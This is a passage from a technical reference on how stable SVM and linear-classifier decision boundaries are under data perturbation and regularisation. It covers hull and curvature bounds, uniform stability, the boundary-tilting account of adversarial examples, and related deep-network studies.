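3. The differences between points of the two old hulls form a convex set, and d is its shortest member. If e·d were less than r², moving a little way from d towards e would give a shorter vector, so e·d ≥ r². Hence d'·d ≥ r² - 2εr.

4. Expanding the square gives ||d' - d||² = r'² + r² - 2d'·d ≤ (r + 2ε)² - r² + 4εr = 8εr + 4ε².

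Since r = 2γ, dividing by r² and taking the square root gives

||d' - d|| / ||d|| ≤ √(4ε/γ + (ε/γ)²),

which is about 2√(ε/γ) when ε is much smaller than γ. The bound contains the margin but neither the smallest singular value σ_min nor the number of points, and it allows all the points to move at once.

The angle θ between the old and new weight vectors has a slightly sharper bound. Exchanging the old and new data in step 3 gives d'·d ≥ r'² - 2εr'. For ε < γ, dividing whichever inequality belongs to the longer of the two vectors by rr' gives

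cos θ ≥ 1 - ε/γ.

Moving the data points by 1% of the margin can turn the boundary by at most 8 degrees, moving them by 10% can turn it by at most 26 degrees, and moving them by half the margin can turn it by at most 60 degrees. At ε = γ the bound reaches 90 degrees and guarantees nothing, because the two classes can meet, leaving no hard-margin SVM to compare.

A turned boundary may still classify the data correctly. The old boundary separates the moved points with a margin of at least γ - ε, so the refitted SVM's margin is at least that large. Each original point lies within ε of its moved copy, so it is on the correct side of the new boundary and at least γ - 2ε from it. If every point moves by less than half the margin, refitting therefore changes none of the original points' labels. Refitting the two-point interpolator did change them, because a move of 0.02 swapped the labels on the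 two sides of its boundary.

### What happens along a low-variance direction

A four-point example, original to this reference, shows how the SVM avoids dividing by a small singular value. The positive points are (1.01, h) and (0.99, -h), and the negative points are (-0.99, h) and (-1.01, -h). As h shrinks, so does the variance in the vertical direction. Only the weight vector (1, -0.01/h) with offset zero gives each point a score equal to its label, 1 or -1. If the points at height h move left by 0.02 and those at height -h move right by 0.02, the interpolator becomes (1, 0.01/h).

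| Height h | Turn of the interpolator | Turn of the hard-margin SVM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1° | 1.1° |
| 0.1 | 11.4° | 11.4° |
| 0.01 | 90° | 1.2° |
| 0.001 | 169° | 0.1° |

The margin is about 1 in every row, so by the angle bound the SVM can turn by at most about 11.5 degrees. At h = 0.1 it comes within a tenth of a degree of that limit, so the bound is nearly the best possible for small moves. Moves of 2% of the margin turn the boundary by 11 degrees here, so a large margin does not make the turn proportional to the move.

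The SVM and the interpolator agree in the first two rows because all four points lie on the margin. Below a height of about 0.1, fitting all four scores exactly would require so much vertical weight that the SVM has a larger margin with two of the points outside it. Its weight vector then depends only on the closest pair of points from opposite classes, which the vertical coordinate hardly affects.

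Carmichael and Marron prove a general fact behind this behaviour. The hard-margin SVM's direction is always the one along which each class's support vectors project to a single point, with those two points as far apart as possible. The SVM therefore interpolates its own support vectors. While the set of support vectors stays the same, the SVM's weights can change quickly, at a rate that depends on the smallest singular value of those vectors. The hull bound limits how far such a change can go before points leave or join the set. A high rate of change is compatible with this bound because the square root in the bound has an infinite slope at zero.

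The margin can be small when σ_min is small, but it doesn't have to be. For n linearly independent points, the minimum-norm interpolator has norm at most √n/σ_min. It satisfies the SVM's constraints, so the margin γ is at least σ_min/√n. The margin can be far larger than this, as in the last row of the table. It will be small if the classes differ only along a low-variance direction, and then the SVM also needs a large weight along that direction.

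### Soft margins and uniform stability

The soft-margin SVM has the same optimality conditions as the hard-margin SVM, except that each coefficient is also capped at C, so 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C, and every point that falls short of its required score has αᵢ = C. Points outside the margin still have no influence. For separable data, no coefficient in the hard-margin solution can exceed its class total, 1/(2γ²). When C is larger than this, the cap has no effect and the soft-margin and hard-margin solutions coincide, which agrees with the threshold that Carmichael and Marron derive from the gap between the hulls.

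Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, give a way to measure the influence of one training point. A fitting procedure has uniform stability β if removing any one point from any training set of size n changes the loss on any possible input and label by at most β. They prove a bound on β for a large family of regularised methods. For the SVM without offset, which minimises

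(1/n) Σ max(0, 1 - yᵢ w·xᵢ) + λ||w||²,

the bound is β ≤ κ²/(2λn), where κ is the largest possible length of an input.

The proof uses the curvature of the term λ||w||², which makes the objective rise by at least λd² at a distance d from its minimum. Let v be the change in w when point i leaves the training set. The bound applies with d = ||v|| both to the objective with the point and to the objective without it. Adding the two inequalities cancels every term of the objectives except the loss at the removed point, which gives 2λ||v||² ≤ |v·xᵢ|/n ≤ κ||v||/n, so ||v|| ≤ κ/(2λn). The score of an input of length at most κ then changes by at most κ²/(2λn), and the loss changes by no more than the score.

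In the notation used earlier, C = 1/(2λn), so the bound is Cκ². If C is fixed, more data do not improve the bound. It falls in proportion to 1/n only if λ is fixed, which means lowering C as n grows. When C is very large, the bound exceeds any change in score that matters.

Stability in this sense applies to scores. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that if the loss only records whether a label is right, β can only be 0 or 1. An input keeps its label when a training point is removed if the absolute value of its score is greater than β, but an input closer to the boundary may change label.

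Bousquet and Elisseeff also prove a similar bound for regularised least squares, β ≤ 2κ²B²/(λn) for target values between 0 and B. This method has no margin and is trained to match every label, yet its bound falls at the same rate as the SVM's. Much of the soft-margin SVM's stability must therefore come from the penalty on ||w||, which other methods can also use. Bousquet and Elisseeff conclude that their approach gives no useful guarantee for procedures that only minimise training error, a description that fits an unregularised interpolator.

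Uniform stability concerns removed or replaced points, but the same curvature argument covers small displacements. Let c be the sum of the distances that all the training points move. A classifier with weights w sees its total loss change by at most c||w||, and comparing the old and new soft-margin solutions gives

||w' - w||² ≤ Cc(||w|| + ||w'||).

This derivation is original to this reference. It also holds with an offset, because moving a point changes its score only through w. The result again contains a square root, with the penalty C in place of a guaranteed margin.

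### The offset is an exception

Bousquet and Elisseeff left open whether their result could include the offset b. Carmichael and Marron show why the offset is a problem. They drew 20 points for each of two classes from normal distributions with means 4 apart, then added one more point to the positive class. With a small enough C, the SVM assigned every point to the positive class, although w pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference between the class means.

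This happens because the two classes must have equal total coefficients. When C is tiny, so is w, and almost every point falls short of its required score, so its coefficient reaches the maximum, C. If one class has more points, the totals can balance only if some of the larger class's coefficients are below C, and this pushes the boundary past the smaller class.

The bound does not hold unchanged once b is included, because b can change sharply and move the boundary even when w is stable. Suppose there are m + 1 positive and m negative points, and C is close to zero. Since w is nearly zero, only b matters, and minimising the total loss gives b ≈ 1. Replacing one positive point with a negative one reverses the majority and gives b ≈ -1. Every score changes by about 2, while the bound for replacing one point, 2Cκ², is close to zero. Nobody would choose such a C in practice, because the classifier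 then assigns every point to the larger class.

### Regularisation as protection against a worst-case shift

Regularisation and robustness are linked more directly in Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*. They imagine an adversary who may shift the training points by δ₁, ..., δₙ, subject to a limit c on the total distance Σ||δᵢ||. The adversary can spend the whole budget on one point or spread it over many. Xu and colleagues prove that if no hyperplane separates the training data, the following two problems have the same solutions:

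minimise over w and b the largest value of Σ max(0, 1 - yᵢ(w·(xᵢ - δᵢ) + b)) that the adversary can reach,

minimise c||w|| + Σ max(0, 1 - yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

The proof calculates the worst case for fixed w and b. Shifting point i raises its loss by at most ||w|| ||δᵢ||, so the whole budget raises the total by at most c||w||. The adversary can reach this limit because the data are not separable, which means some training point lies on the wrong side of the boundary. Its loss is already positive, so shifting it further in the wrong direction raises the loss in proportion to the distance. Using the whole budget on that point adds exactly c||w||. The two objectives are therefore equal for every w and b, and so they have the same solutions.

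If the data are separable, part of the adversary's budget may have no effect. A point with a score of 3 has no loss, and a shift that lowers its score to 2 still produces none, so c||w|| is only an upper limit on how much the adversary can increase the loss. The worst-case problem then no longer singles out the SVM. If c is smaller than the largest possible margin, scaling up the widest-margin weight vector, or any other whose margin exceeds c, eventually brings the worst-case loss to zero. Short summaries of the theorem can leave out the condition that the data are not separable, as *Gaussian Robust Classification* (Ginodi, 2010) does.

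The usual soft-margin SVM penalises ½||w||² instead of ||w||. Xu and colleagues note that the two forms are equivalent if the trade-off parameter is adjusted. Comparing their optimality conditions gives the conversion c = ||w||/C, where w is the fitted weight vector. If ||w|| = 2 and C = 0.1, the classifier is optimal against a total shift of 20, or 0.02 per point when spread evenly over 1,000 training points.

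The budget limits the damage. If every point could move by c at once, the total shift could reach nc, and the penalty could be as large as nc||w||. Xu and colleagues consider this assumption too cautious for ordinary noise, which rarely pushes every point in its worst direction. It may be the right model for an attacker who can alter every input.

In the theorem, the learner chooses w first, the adversary then shifts the training points, and the learner does not refit the classifier. These shifts are what this report calls test perturbations, although they are applied to training points, so the theorem does not bound how far the boundary moves under a training perturbation. The displacement bound derived from curvature covers that case.

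### Changing the data, the penalty and the kernel together

In practice a change in the data can also change the procedure's settings, because analysts often choose the regularisation strength and the kernel by trying several options on the data. A kernel SVM maps each input to a feature space, often with infinitely many dimensions, and fits a linear SVM there. The kernel k(x, x') gives the dot product of two mapped inputs, so the computer never has to calculate the mapping.

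Xu and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Christmann and Steinwart showing that many kernel classifiers, including the SVM, have a finite influence function. This function measures the effect of contaminating the data distribution by an infinitesimal amount. *Total stability of kernel methods* (2017) treats simultaneous changes in the distribution, λ and the kernel. The original theorem required regularisation above a fixed positive level and a differentiable loss, which excludes the SVM's loss.

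Köhler and Christmann (2021), in *Total Stability of SVMs and Localized SVMs*, removed both requirements. For the SVM's loss, and again without an offset, the largest difference between the two fitted scores at any input is at most

(1/λ) × [κ²T + (κ²/λ)|λ₁ - λ₂| + ½K + κ√K].

Here λ is the smaller of the two regularisation strengths, κ² is the largest value of k(x, x) under either kernel, K is the largest difference between the kernels, and T is the total variation distance between the data distributions. Replacing one of n training points makes T at most 2/n.

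The bound limits the effect of some changes more than others. Let κ = 1 and λ = 0.1. Replacing 10 of 10,000 training points changes no score by more than 0.02. If λ rises from 0.1 to 0.11, the bound allows scores to change by as much as 1, which is as large as the score of a point on the margin. For a kernel difference of 0.0001, it allows a change of about 0.1, nearly all from the square-root term.

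Total variation is a poor measure of small displacements because it depends only on whether points coincide. Moving every point by a millionth of a unit gives T = 2, the same as replacing the entire data set, and the bound of 2κ²/λ is then uninformative. The hull and curvature bounds cover small displacements, but neither covers changes in the settings.

Köhler and Christmann also show that localised SVMs can lose this kind of stability when their regions change. A localised SVM divides the input space into regions and fits a separate SVM in each, which saves computing time on large data sets. If the regions stay fixed, the combined classifier is about as stable as the separate SVMs. In their example, inputs lie between -1 and 1, and the noisy target jumps at zero. Moving the border between two regions from 0 to 0.05 changed the fitted function by up to about 0.95, but by only about 0.06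 on average. A procedure that uses the data to choose its regions can therefore be unstable near the borders even if the SVM in each region is stable.

### Inputs outside the training set

The guarantee against test perturbations is limited because a new input can lie much closer to the boundary than any training point does. For the hard-margin SVM, the optimality conditions let us bound how often new inputs fall short of the margin. Removing a random training point and refitting gives an SVM trained on n - 1 points, and the removed point is a fair test of it because all the points come from the same distribution. If the removed point was not a support vector, refitting does not change the classifier, and the point lies on the correct side, at least a full margin from the boundary. So the chance that a new input is misclassified or falls inside the margin is, on average over training sets,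 at most the expected number of support vectors divided by n. This bound is 3% with 30 support vectors among 1,000 points, and 100% when every point is a support vector.

For the soft-margin SVM without offset, Bousquet and Elisseeff turn uniform stability into a bound on the error rate. With probability at least 1 - q, the error rate on new inputs is at most the average training loss, with each point's loss capped at 1, plus

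κ²/(λn) + (1 + 2κ²/λ)√(ln(1/q)/(2n)).

With κ = 1, λ = 0.1, n = 10,000 and q = 0.05, the added terms come to about 0.26. With λ = 0.01 they exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative. The same argument covers perturbed inputs if the loss is changed to count a point as a full error at scores up to ½ and as no error at scores of 1 or more. It then bounds the share of new inputs that are misclassified or lie within 1/(2||w||) of the boundary, and the added terms roughly double, to 0.50. These figures are worst cases over all distributions, and actual error may be much lower.

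Xu and colleagues instead treat the test set as a shifted copy of the training set. They pair each test point with a training point of the same label within distance c and show that the share of unpaired points tends to zero as the data grow. From this they prove that the regularised SVM approaches the best achievable error, and they take this as evidence that robustness explains why SVMs predict well on new data. However, the share of unpaired points may fall very slowly in high dimensions. The proof divides the input space into cells of side c/√p. For inputs in a ten-dimensional cube of side 1, with c = 0.5, that makes about 280 million cells per class, and the proof would need some 300 billion points to guarantee that 90% of them are paired. The argument is therefore a weak account of what happens with realistic amounts of data in hundreds of dimensions.

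### The norm in which the margin is large

These distances are Euclidean, but a disturbance may instead change each coordinate of an input by up to s. The score can then change by up to s times the sum of the absolute weights, which can be as large as s√p||w||. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, √p is 28, so a Euclidean margin of 1 guarantees protection only against changes of about 0.036 per pixel. The classifier can withstand larger changes if its weight is concentrated on fewer pixels.

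Xu and colleagues' theorem also covers other norms. The penalty on w must be the dual of the norm that limits the shifts. This dual norm is the largest value of w·δ over shifts δ of size 1. Protecting against changes of up to s in every coordinate therefore requires penalising the sum of the absolute weights. They observe that standard regularisation in effect assumes that disturbances are equally likely to be harmful in every direction. They suggest learning the real shape of the disturbances by splitting the training set in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other.

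This choice affects how dangerous low-variance directions are. If disturbances have the same covariance Σ as the data, the right penalty is proportional to √(wᵀΣw). Weight on a low-variance direction then adds almost no penalty and is nearly harmless, because disturbances along that direction are as small as the variation in the data. Large weights there are dangerous when disturbances are bigger than the data's own variation, which can happen when an attacker chooses them or a new instrument adds noise. The Euclidean penalty guards against that case. Ginodi's alternative replaces each training point with a cloud of normally distributed noise whose shape an adversary picks within a limit. In his experiments, the resulting classifiers did as well as SVMs and sometimes slightly better.

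With a kernel, the margin is a distance in feature space and must be converted to a distance in input space. For the Gaussian kernel exp(-||x - x'||²/(2s²)), moving an input by δ moves its image in feature space by at most ||δ||/s, so if the margin there is γ, no input change shorter than sγ can alter a training point's classification. This distance is short when the kernel is narrow. Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this conversion. They also note that data are always separable under a Gaussian kernel, so for these SVMs regularisation gives only an upper limit on the damage an adversary can do.

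### Small margins

A single added point can greatly reduce a large margin. With positive points at (1, 1) and (1, -1) and negative points at (-1, 1) and (-1, -1), the hard-margin SVM has w = (1, 0), a margin of 1 and coefficients that sum to 0.5 in each class. Adding a negative point at (1, 1.1), just above a positive one, leaves the classes separable but reduces the margin to 0.034 and turns the boundary by about 44 degrees. The new point's coefficient is about 410. Moving it 0.1 to the right, to (1.1, 1.1), puts the positive point (1, 1) on the line between two negative points, so no hard-margin SVM exists.

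The hull bound holds throughout this example but gives very little information, because ε/γ is about 3 for a move of 0.1. The hard-margin SVM has to fit the new point whether it is an outlier, a labelling mistake or a real member of its class.

On the original four points, the soft-margin SVM with C = 1 gives the same solution as the hard-margin SVM. When the new point is added, its coefficient cannot exceed 1, and the solution becomes w = (1, -0.1) with b = -0.1. The boundary turns by 5.7 degrees and leaves the new point on the wrong side. Moving that point to (1.1, 1.1) does not change w or b. With the new point in its original position, a large enough C would bring back the hard-margin solution, whose boundary turns by 44 degrees. Weakly regularised SVMs fitted to images can likewise separate every training point with a boundary that runs very close to some of them.

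## The view that too little regularisation tilts the boundary along low-variance directions

A classifier can label every training image correctly and still misclassify an image after a change too small to see. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, attribute this to boundary tilting, the rotation of a boundary towards directions in which the data barely vary. Tilting changes few predictions, so a weakly regularised classifier can tilt its boundary to fit a few difficult training points. The tilted boundary then lies close to nearly all the data, so small perturbations at test time can change the classifier's predictions.

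Tanay and Griffin dispute the explanation that Goodfellow and co-workers proposed in 2014, which attributes this sensitivity to linearity in high dimensions. If every pixel changes by a tiny amount in the direction that its weight favours, the score changes by an amount that grows with the number of pixels. Tanay and Griffin argue that the score grows at the same rate, so the ratio of the change to the score stays constant. They enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, fitted a linear SVM at each size, and measured how far they had to move the images before 99% were misclassified. The distance was 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or roughly 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool.

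### The deviation angle

The nearest-centroid classifier assigns an input to the class whose mean is closer. If the class means are i and j, the classifier's weight vector points along j - i and its boundary passes through the midpoint between them. The deviation angle δ of any other linear classifier is the angle between its weight vector and j - i.

To see why this angle measures the strength of adversarial examples, reflect an input in the boundary. The reflection, or mirror image, has the same score with the opposite sign, so the classifier is as confident about it as about the original. If the mirror image of a 3 looks like a 7, the classifier has done nothing wrong. If it still looks like the same 3, it is a strong adversarial example. Tanay and Griffin apply this test to the class mean i, whose mirror image is m. They define adversarial strength as

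arctan(||j - m|| / ||i - m||),

which is zero when m coincides with the other class mean and approaches a right angle as m approaches i.

Suppose the boundary passes through the midpoint between the class means, and let a be half the distance between them. The mean i then lies a cos δ from the boundary, so ||i - m|| = 2a cos δ. Reflection preserves the distance to the midpoint, so i, j and m lie on a circle whose diameter is the segment from i to j. The angle at m is therefore a right angle, and Pythagoras gives ||j - m|| = 2a sin δ. The ratio is tan δ and the strength is δ. A boundary that misses the midpoint is closer to one class mean, and adversarial examples are stronger for that class.

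A follow-up article, Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, gives the angle a more direct meaning. For two classes of equal size, the average distance from the training points to the boundary is

½||j - i|| cos δ,

where misclassified points count as negative. The offset b drops out because it adds to the distances of one class what it takes from the other. At a deviation of 60 degrees the average distance is half its maximum, and at 87 degrees it is about a twentieth. The nearest-centroid classifier has the largest average distance of all linear classifiers, but an average says little about the points nearest the boundary, and this classifier often leaves many points on the wrong side.

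### How many labels change when a boundary tilts

Let z be a low-variance direction and y a direction perpendicular to it, and let the weight vector be (cos θ) y + (sin θ) z. Increasing θ tilts the weight vector towards z. Assume the data's y and z components are jointly normal and uncorrelated, with variances v_y and v_z and their mean on the boundary.

If the two variances were equal, the cloud of points would look the same from every direction. Rotating the boundary by an angle φ would then sweep out two opposite wedges and relabel a share φ/π of the points. Unequal variances reduce to this case if we divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which leaves every point on the side of the boundary where it was. In the new coordinates the weight vector has a tilt θ' with tan θ' = √(v_z/v_y) tan θ. Tilting from θ₁ to θ₂ therefore relabels a share

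(1/π)[arctan(√(v_z/v_y) tan θ₂) - arctan(√(v_z/v_y) tan θ₁)].

In Tanay and Griffin's example, the variances are v_y = 1 and v_z = 10⁻⁶, and the boundary tilts from 10% to 90% of a right angle. This 72-degree rotation is about a third of a degree in the rescaled coordinates, so only 0.2% of the points change label. The table extends their example to larger tilts and adds the typical distance from a point to the boundary, √(v_y cos²θ + v_z sin²θ), where θ is the tilt angle.

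| Tilt θ | Share of points relabelled since 9° | Typical distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 9° | 0 | 0.99 |
| 81° | 0.2% | 0.16 |
| 89.1° | 2.0% | 0.016 |
| 89.91° | 18% | 0.002 |

From the first row to the third, the distance shrinks by a factor of about 60, while 98% of the predictions stay the same. If the variance along z is zero, tilting the boundary by less than 90 degrees changes no point's predicted label.

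If z is also perpendicular to j - i, the deviation angle satisfies cos δ = cos θ cos φ, where φ is the angle between y and j - i. Tilting towards z then pushes δ towards a right angle whatever φ is. So if the data have a direction of low enough variance, any linear classifier can be tilted into another that makes almost the same predictions but has arbitrarily strong adversarial examples. This proves that such classifiers exist but doesn't explain why a fitting procedure would produce one.

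### How C controls the angle

This follows from the optimality conditions for the soft-margin SVM. When C is tiny, almost every coefficient equals C, so w is approximately C Σ yᵢxᵢ. For two classes of n/2 points each, this equals C(n/2)(j - i), which points in the nearest-centroid direction.

The 2018 article explains the same effect through the loss. A score is the length of w multiplied by a distance to the boundary, so ||w|| sets the scale on which the loss measures distances. When w is short, all the scores lie close to zero, where the SVM's loss is a straight line, so minimising the loss means maximising the average distance. When w is long, correctly classified points contribute almost nothing unless they nearly touch the boundary, so minimising the loss means reducing how far misclassified points lie on the wrong side, even if the boundary ends up close to all the other points. Logistic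 regression has the same two extremes.

The article's simplest illustration is a training set with one noisy point. A weakly regularised SVM tilts its boundary steeply to classify that point correctly, while a strongly regularised one misclassifies it and keeps its boundary upright. However, when Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on every pair of handwritten digits, with 3,000 images per class and 81 regularisation strengths, test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. At the strongest settings, the direction of w was close to ideal by their measure, but the offset was badly placed and error was very high for some pairs, such as 1s and 8s.

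### A toy problem with corrupted images

To show how tilting happens, Tanay and Griffin built two classes of images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly, which is the nearest-centroid solution. Reflecting an image from the black class across the SVM's boundary produces a genuine image of the white class, so this linear classifier on 10,000 pixels has no adversarial examples.

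They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise but kept the labels. No rule can do better than guess on those images, so the lowest achievable error is 2.5%. A soft-margin SVM had a training error of 2.2% and deviated from the nearest-centroid direction by about 3 degrees. The hard-margin SVM had a training error of zero and deviated by about 87 degrees. Its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like fine-grained noise.

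The tilt comes from using right-half weights to fit the corrupted images. A pattern of right-half weights that sums to zero adds nothing to the score of a clean image, whose right half is constant, but it changes the score of a corrupted image, whose right half is random. If the data set has the same size as before, about 500 images are corrupted, and there are 4,999 independent patterns of this kind, more than enough to give every corrupted image a score that matches its label. The data set's variance along these patterns is only a twentieth of the variance of a left-half pixel, because 95% of the images contribute none.

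The hard-margin SVM maximises the smallest distance from a training point to the boundary, yet its average distance here is tiny. The class means differ by 0.95 in each right-half pixel, so they lie about 67 apart. By the cosine formula, the average distance to the boundary is about 34 for the soft-margin SVM and 1.6 for the hard-margin one. About half of the corrupted images lie on the wrong side of the upright boundary, so it cannot be the hard-margin solution. Only steeply tilted boundaries separate all the training images, and the hard-margin SVM has the widest margin among them. The distances of the clean images don't affect this solution once they exceed the margin. Tanay and Griffin compare the outcome to data piling, in which many training points project to the same value along w.

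With an average distance of 1.6, a typical image and its mirror image are 3.2 apart, or about 0.03 per pixel if the change is spread evenly over the image. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so such a change is hard to see.

### Handwritten 3s and 7s

Real images behave in much the same way. Tanay and Griffin trained soft-margin SVMs to separate 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using seven values of C from 10⁻⁵ to 10. The deviation angle rose almost linearly with log₁₀C, from 0.048 of a right angle at the smallest C to 0.92 at the largest. By the cosine formula, the average distance to the boundary fell by a factor of about eight.

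Test error was lowest at log₁₀C = -2. At -1, 0 and 1, the training error approached zero while the test error rose. Test accuracy was therefore still improving during the first half of the range, and if the angle grew evenly, roughly half of the deviation had developed by then. The first half of the turn shortens the distance relatively little because cos δ falls slowly at first and is still 0.71 halfway to a right angle.

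Tanay and Griffin measured which directions the boundary tilts towards by removing the part of each weight vector along j - i and splitting the remaining 783 dimensions into 27 groups of 29, in order of decreasing variance. When log₁₀C was between -4 and -2, most of the remaining weight was in high-variance groups. When log₁₀C was -1 or higher, the weight shifted to low-variance groups, and the weight vector, viewed as an image, began to look like random noise. At the setting with the lowest test error, the weight in each group was roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the data in that group. The five groups with no variance had zero weight at every setting.

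The evidence links a large C to both overfitting and small distances to the boundary, at least for this pair of digits. It doesn't identify which training images tilted the boundary, whereas in the toy problem the corrupted images did. The experiment also didn't move the training images and refit the classifier. The stability bounds for soft-margin SVMs cover that kind of change, and they also weaken as C grows.

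### Tilting that improves accuracy and tilting that does not

Tanay and Griffin sort adversarial examples by plotting each linear classifier's error rate against its deviation angle. The nearest-centroid classifier sits at angle zero. Somewhere to its right is the classifier with the lowest error rate that any linear rule can reach, and if several reach it, they take the one with the smallest angle. This gives three types:

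- Type 0 affects the nearest-centroid classifier itself. Its mirror images need not look like members of the other class, even though it has the smallest possible deviation angle.
- Type 1 affects classifiers that deviate by no more than the most accurate one. Along the best of these, a larger angle buys a lower error rate.
- Type 2 affects classifiers that deviate further still. Another linear classifier is at least as accurate and has weaker adversarial examples, so the extra tilt has no benefit.

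In the MNIST experiment, the SVM with log₁₀C = -5 has type 0 examples, SVMs with values from -4 to -2 have type 1, and SVMs with values of -1 or higher have type 2. In the toy problem, the nearest-centroid classifier is the most accurate, so tilting the boundary away from it does not improve accuracy.

The taxonomy requires knowing the most accurate linear classifier, which can only be estimated outside constructed examples. It also sets no limit on how strong type 1 examples can be. If low-variance directions help to predict the label, the most accurate classifier may be steeply tilted, and better regularisation cannot remove the tilt without losing accuracy.

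Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) argue in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* that most adversarial examples observed in practice are type 2. They revisited a logistic regression model from Goodfellow and co-workers' original study that distinguishes 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of unaltered test images, and 99% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. Galloway and colleagues instead initialised the weights to the difference between the two class means and added weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step and acts much like a penalty on ||w||². Error under the same attack fell to 59%, while error on unaltered images rose to 4%.

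They regard this as a good trade, and for many purposes it may be. But the rise in error from 1.6% to 4% means that the original classifier's extra tilt had been improving its accuracy, so at least some of the tilt that weight decay removed was type 1 in the taxonomy. A classifier that errs on 59% of attacked images is also still far from safe, although Galloway and colleagues point out that some images altered this much are ambiguous even to people.

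In a linear model, adversarial training, which adds perturbed inputs to the training set, subtracts a fixed amount from every point's distance to the boundary, whereas weight decay changes the scale on which the loss measures those distances. In a comparison of the two, the adversarially trained model did better against the attack used in its training, with an error of about 29%. But setting a small number of well-chosen pixels to their maximum reduced its accuracy to chance, while the model with weight decay held up reasonably well against both attacks.

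### Why whitening defeats the regulariser

The penalty on ||w||² restrains tilting only if the coordinates are pixels, or something with the same geometry. Whitening replaces the pixels with the principal components of the data, the directions of the right singular vectors, and divides each component by its standard deviation s_r. If the SVM gives a whitened component the weight u_r, the corresponding weight in pixel space is w_r = u_r/s_r. The penalty therefore becomes

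Σ u_r² = Σ s_r²w_r².

The penalty is now the same for a pixel-space weight of 1,000 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.001 as for a weight of 1 in a direction with a standard deviation of 1. This suits disturbances that are larger in directions where the data vary more, but it gives almost no protection against an attacker who can move an image equally far in any direction.

Tanay and Griffin tested whitening and a milder step that rescales each pixel separately. In both cases they chose the C that performed best and then translated the weights back into pixel space.

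| Preprocessing | Test error | Deviation, share of a right angle | Where the largest weights lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel rescaled | 1.2% | 0.95 | A few pixels at the edge of the image |
| Whitening | 1.5% | 1.00 | A few pixels in the top right corner |

Both classifiers were slightly more accurate than those fitted to raw pixels, and both were more tilted than any of the seven. With rescaled pixels, an attacker could change the label by altering pixels that the digit doesn't touch. Following scikit-learn's advice to rescale every coordinate can therefore improve accuracy but remove the protection against small pixel changes.

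For the whitened data, Tanay and Griffin report a distance of about 10⁻¹⁸ between an image and its adversarial example, which they treat as a numerical artefact. Rounding error gave a tiny variance to components that should have had none, and dividing by it produced enormous weights. Discarding components below a minimum variance before rescaling would avoid this. The general argument doesn't depend on this figure, because the boundary also tilts strongly in the model with rescaled pixels, where the artefact is absent.

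### The conjecture about deep networks

The type 2 perturbations in these linear experiments resemble those that fool deep image classifiers, in that both are faint, fine-grained and meaningless to a human viewer. Tanay and Griffin therefore conjectured that the adversarial examples of deep networks are also type 2, caused by overfitting and some non-linear counterpart of boundary tilting. They had no experiments on deep networks to support this. The whitening result already suggested a difficulty, since a network's inner layers transform the pixels, and penalising weights there need not keep the boundary far from the images in pixel space. They also acknowledged that networks with more parameters than training images might be vulnerable however one regularises them.

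In a small first test, reported in the 2018 article, Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet, an early convolutional network, on all ten MNIST digits with weak and with strong weight decay. Strong decay lowered test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and the perturbations needed to fool the network were larger and looked more like parts of digits. Tanay and Griffin add that, in their experience, weight decay helps less as models become more non-linear.

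Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, similarly conjectured that adversarial training works by removing tilt along low-variance directions. They confirmed this for small networks separating two clouds of points in the plane, where training against stronger adversaries removed more of the tilt. On three image datasets they could test the conjecture only indirectly. They trained a generative model to approximate the set of realistic images, and found that adversarial examples lay closer to this set for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. Removing the tilt would be expected to have this effect, but other changes to the boundary could have it too.

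*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) complicates the idea that stronger regularisation is the cure. It studies networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. The directions for different features then cannot all be perpendicular, so a perturbation aimed at one feature also changes others. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a type of image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. As they raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the observed attacks and the pattern predicted from overlapping features rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

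Stevinson and colleagues infer that standard regularisation may create vulnerabilities. But the correlation describes the form of successful attacks and does not show that smaller perturbations succeed as weight decay increases. Their artificial classification task is harder to reconcile with a pure overfitting account. Its labels follow an exact rule, so there are no mislabelled points to overfit. Networks forced to compress the classes into too few dimensions were still vulnerable, whereas 1,000 attacks on networks with one dimension per class all failed. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that overlapping features are sufficient for adversarial examples, so tilting could be another cause.

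Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the distance to the boundary from 100 CIFAR-10 test images. From each image, they searched for the shortest path to the boundary, then for the shortest path perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, so the boundary lies close to an image throughout a large subspace. This counts against an older idea, also rejected by Tanay and Griffin, that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets. It also doesn't fit a flat, tilted boundary. Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, an exact search on a linear classifier with ten classes would find no more than nine directions, because only nine independent score differences exist. If tilting explains these networks' sensitivity, the tilted boundary must be substantially curved.

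Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the distance and curvature of the boundary much more than architecture or test accuracy did. This fits poorly with the view that vulnerability mainly results from poor generalisation, but they did not measure overfitting and leave its relation to boundary shape for future work.

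## The view that low-variance directions carry real signal

A boundary may also tilt towards a low-variance direction because the classes really differ along it. More training data will not remove this tilt, and a classifier that ignores the direction makes more mistakes.

### The most accurate rule for two normal classes

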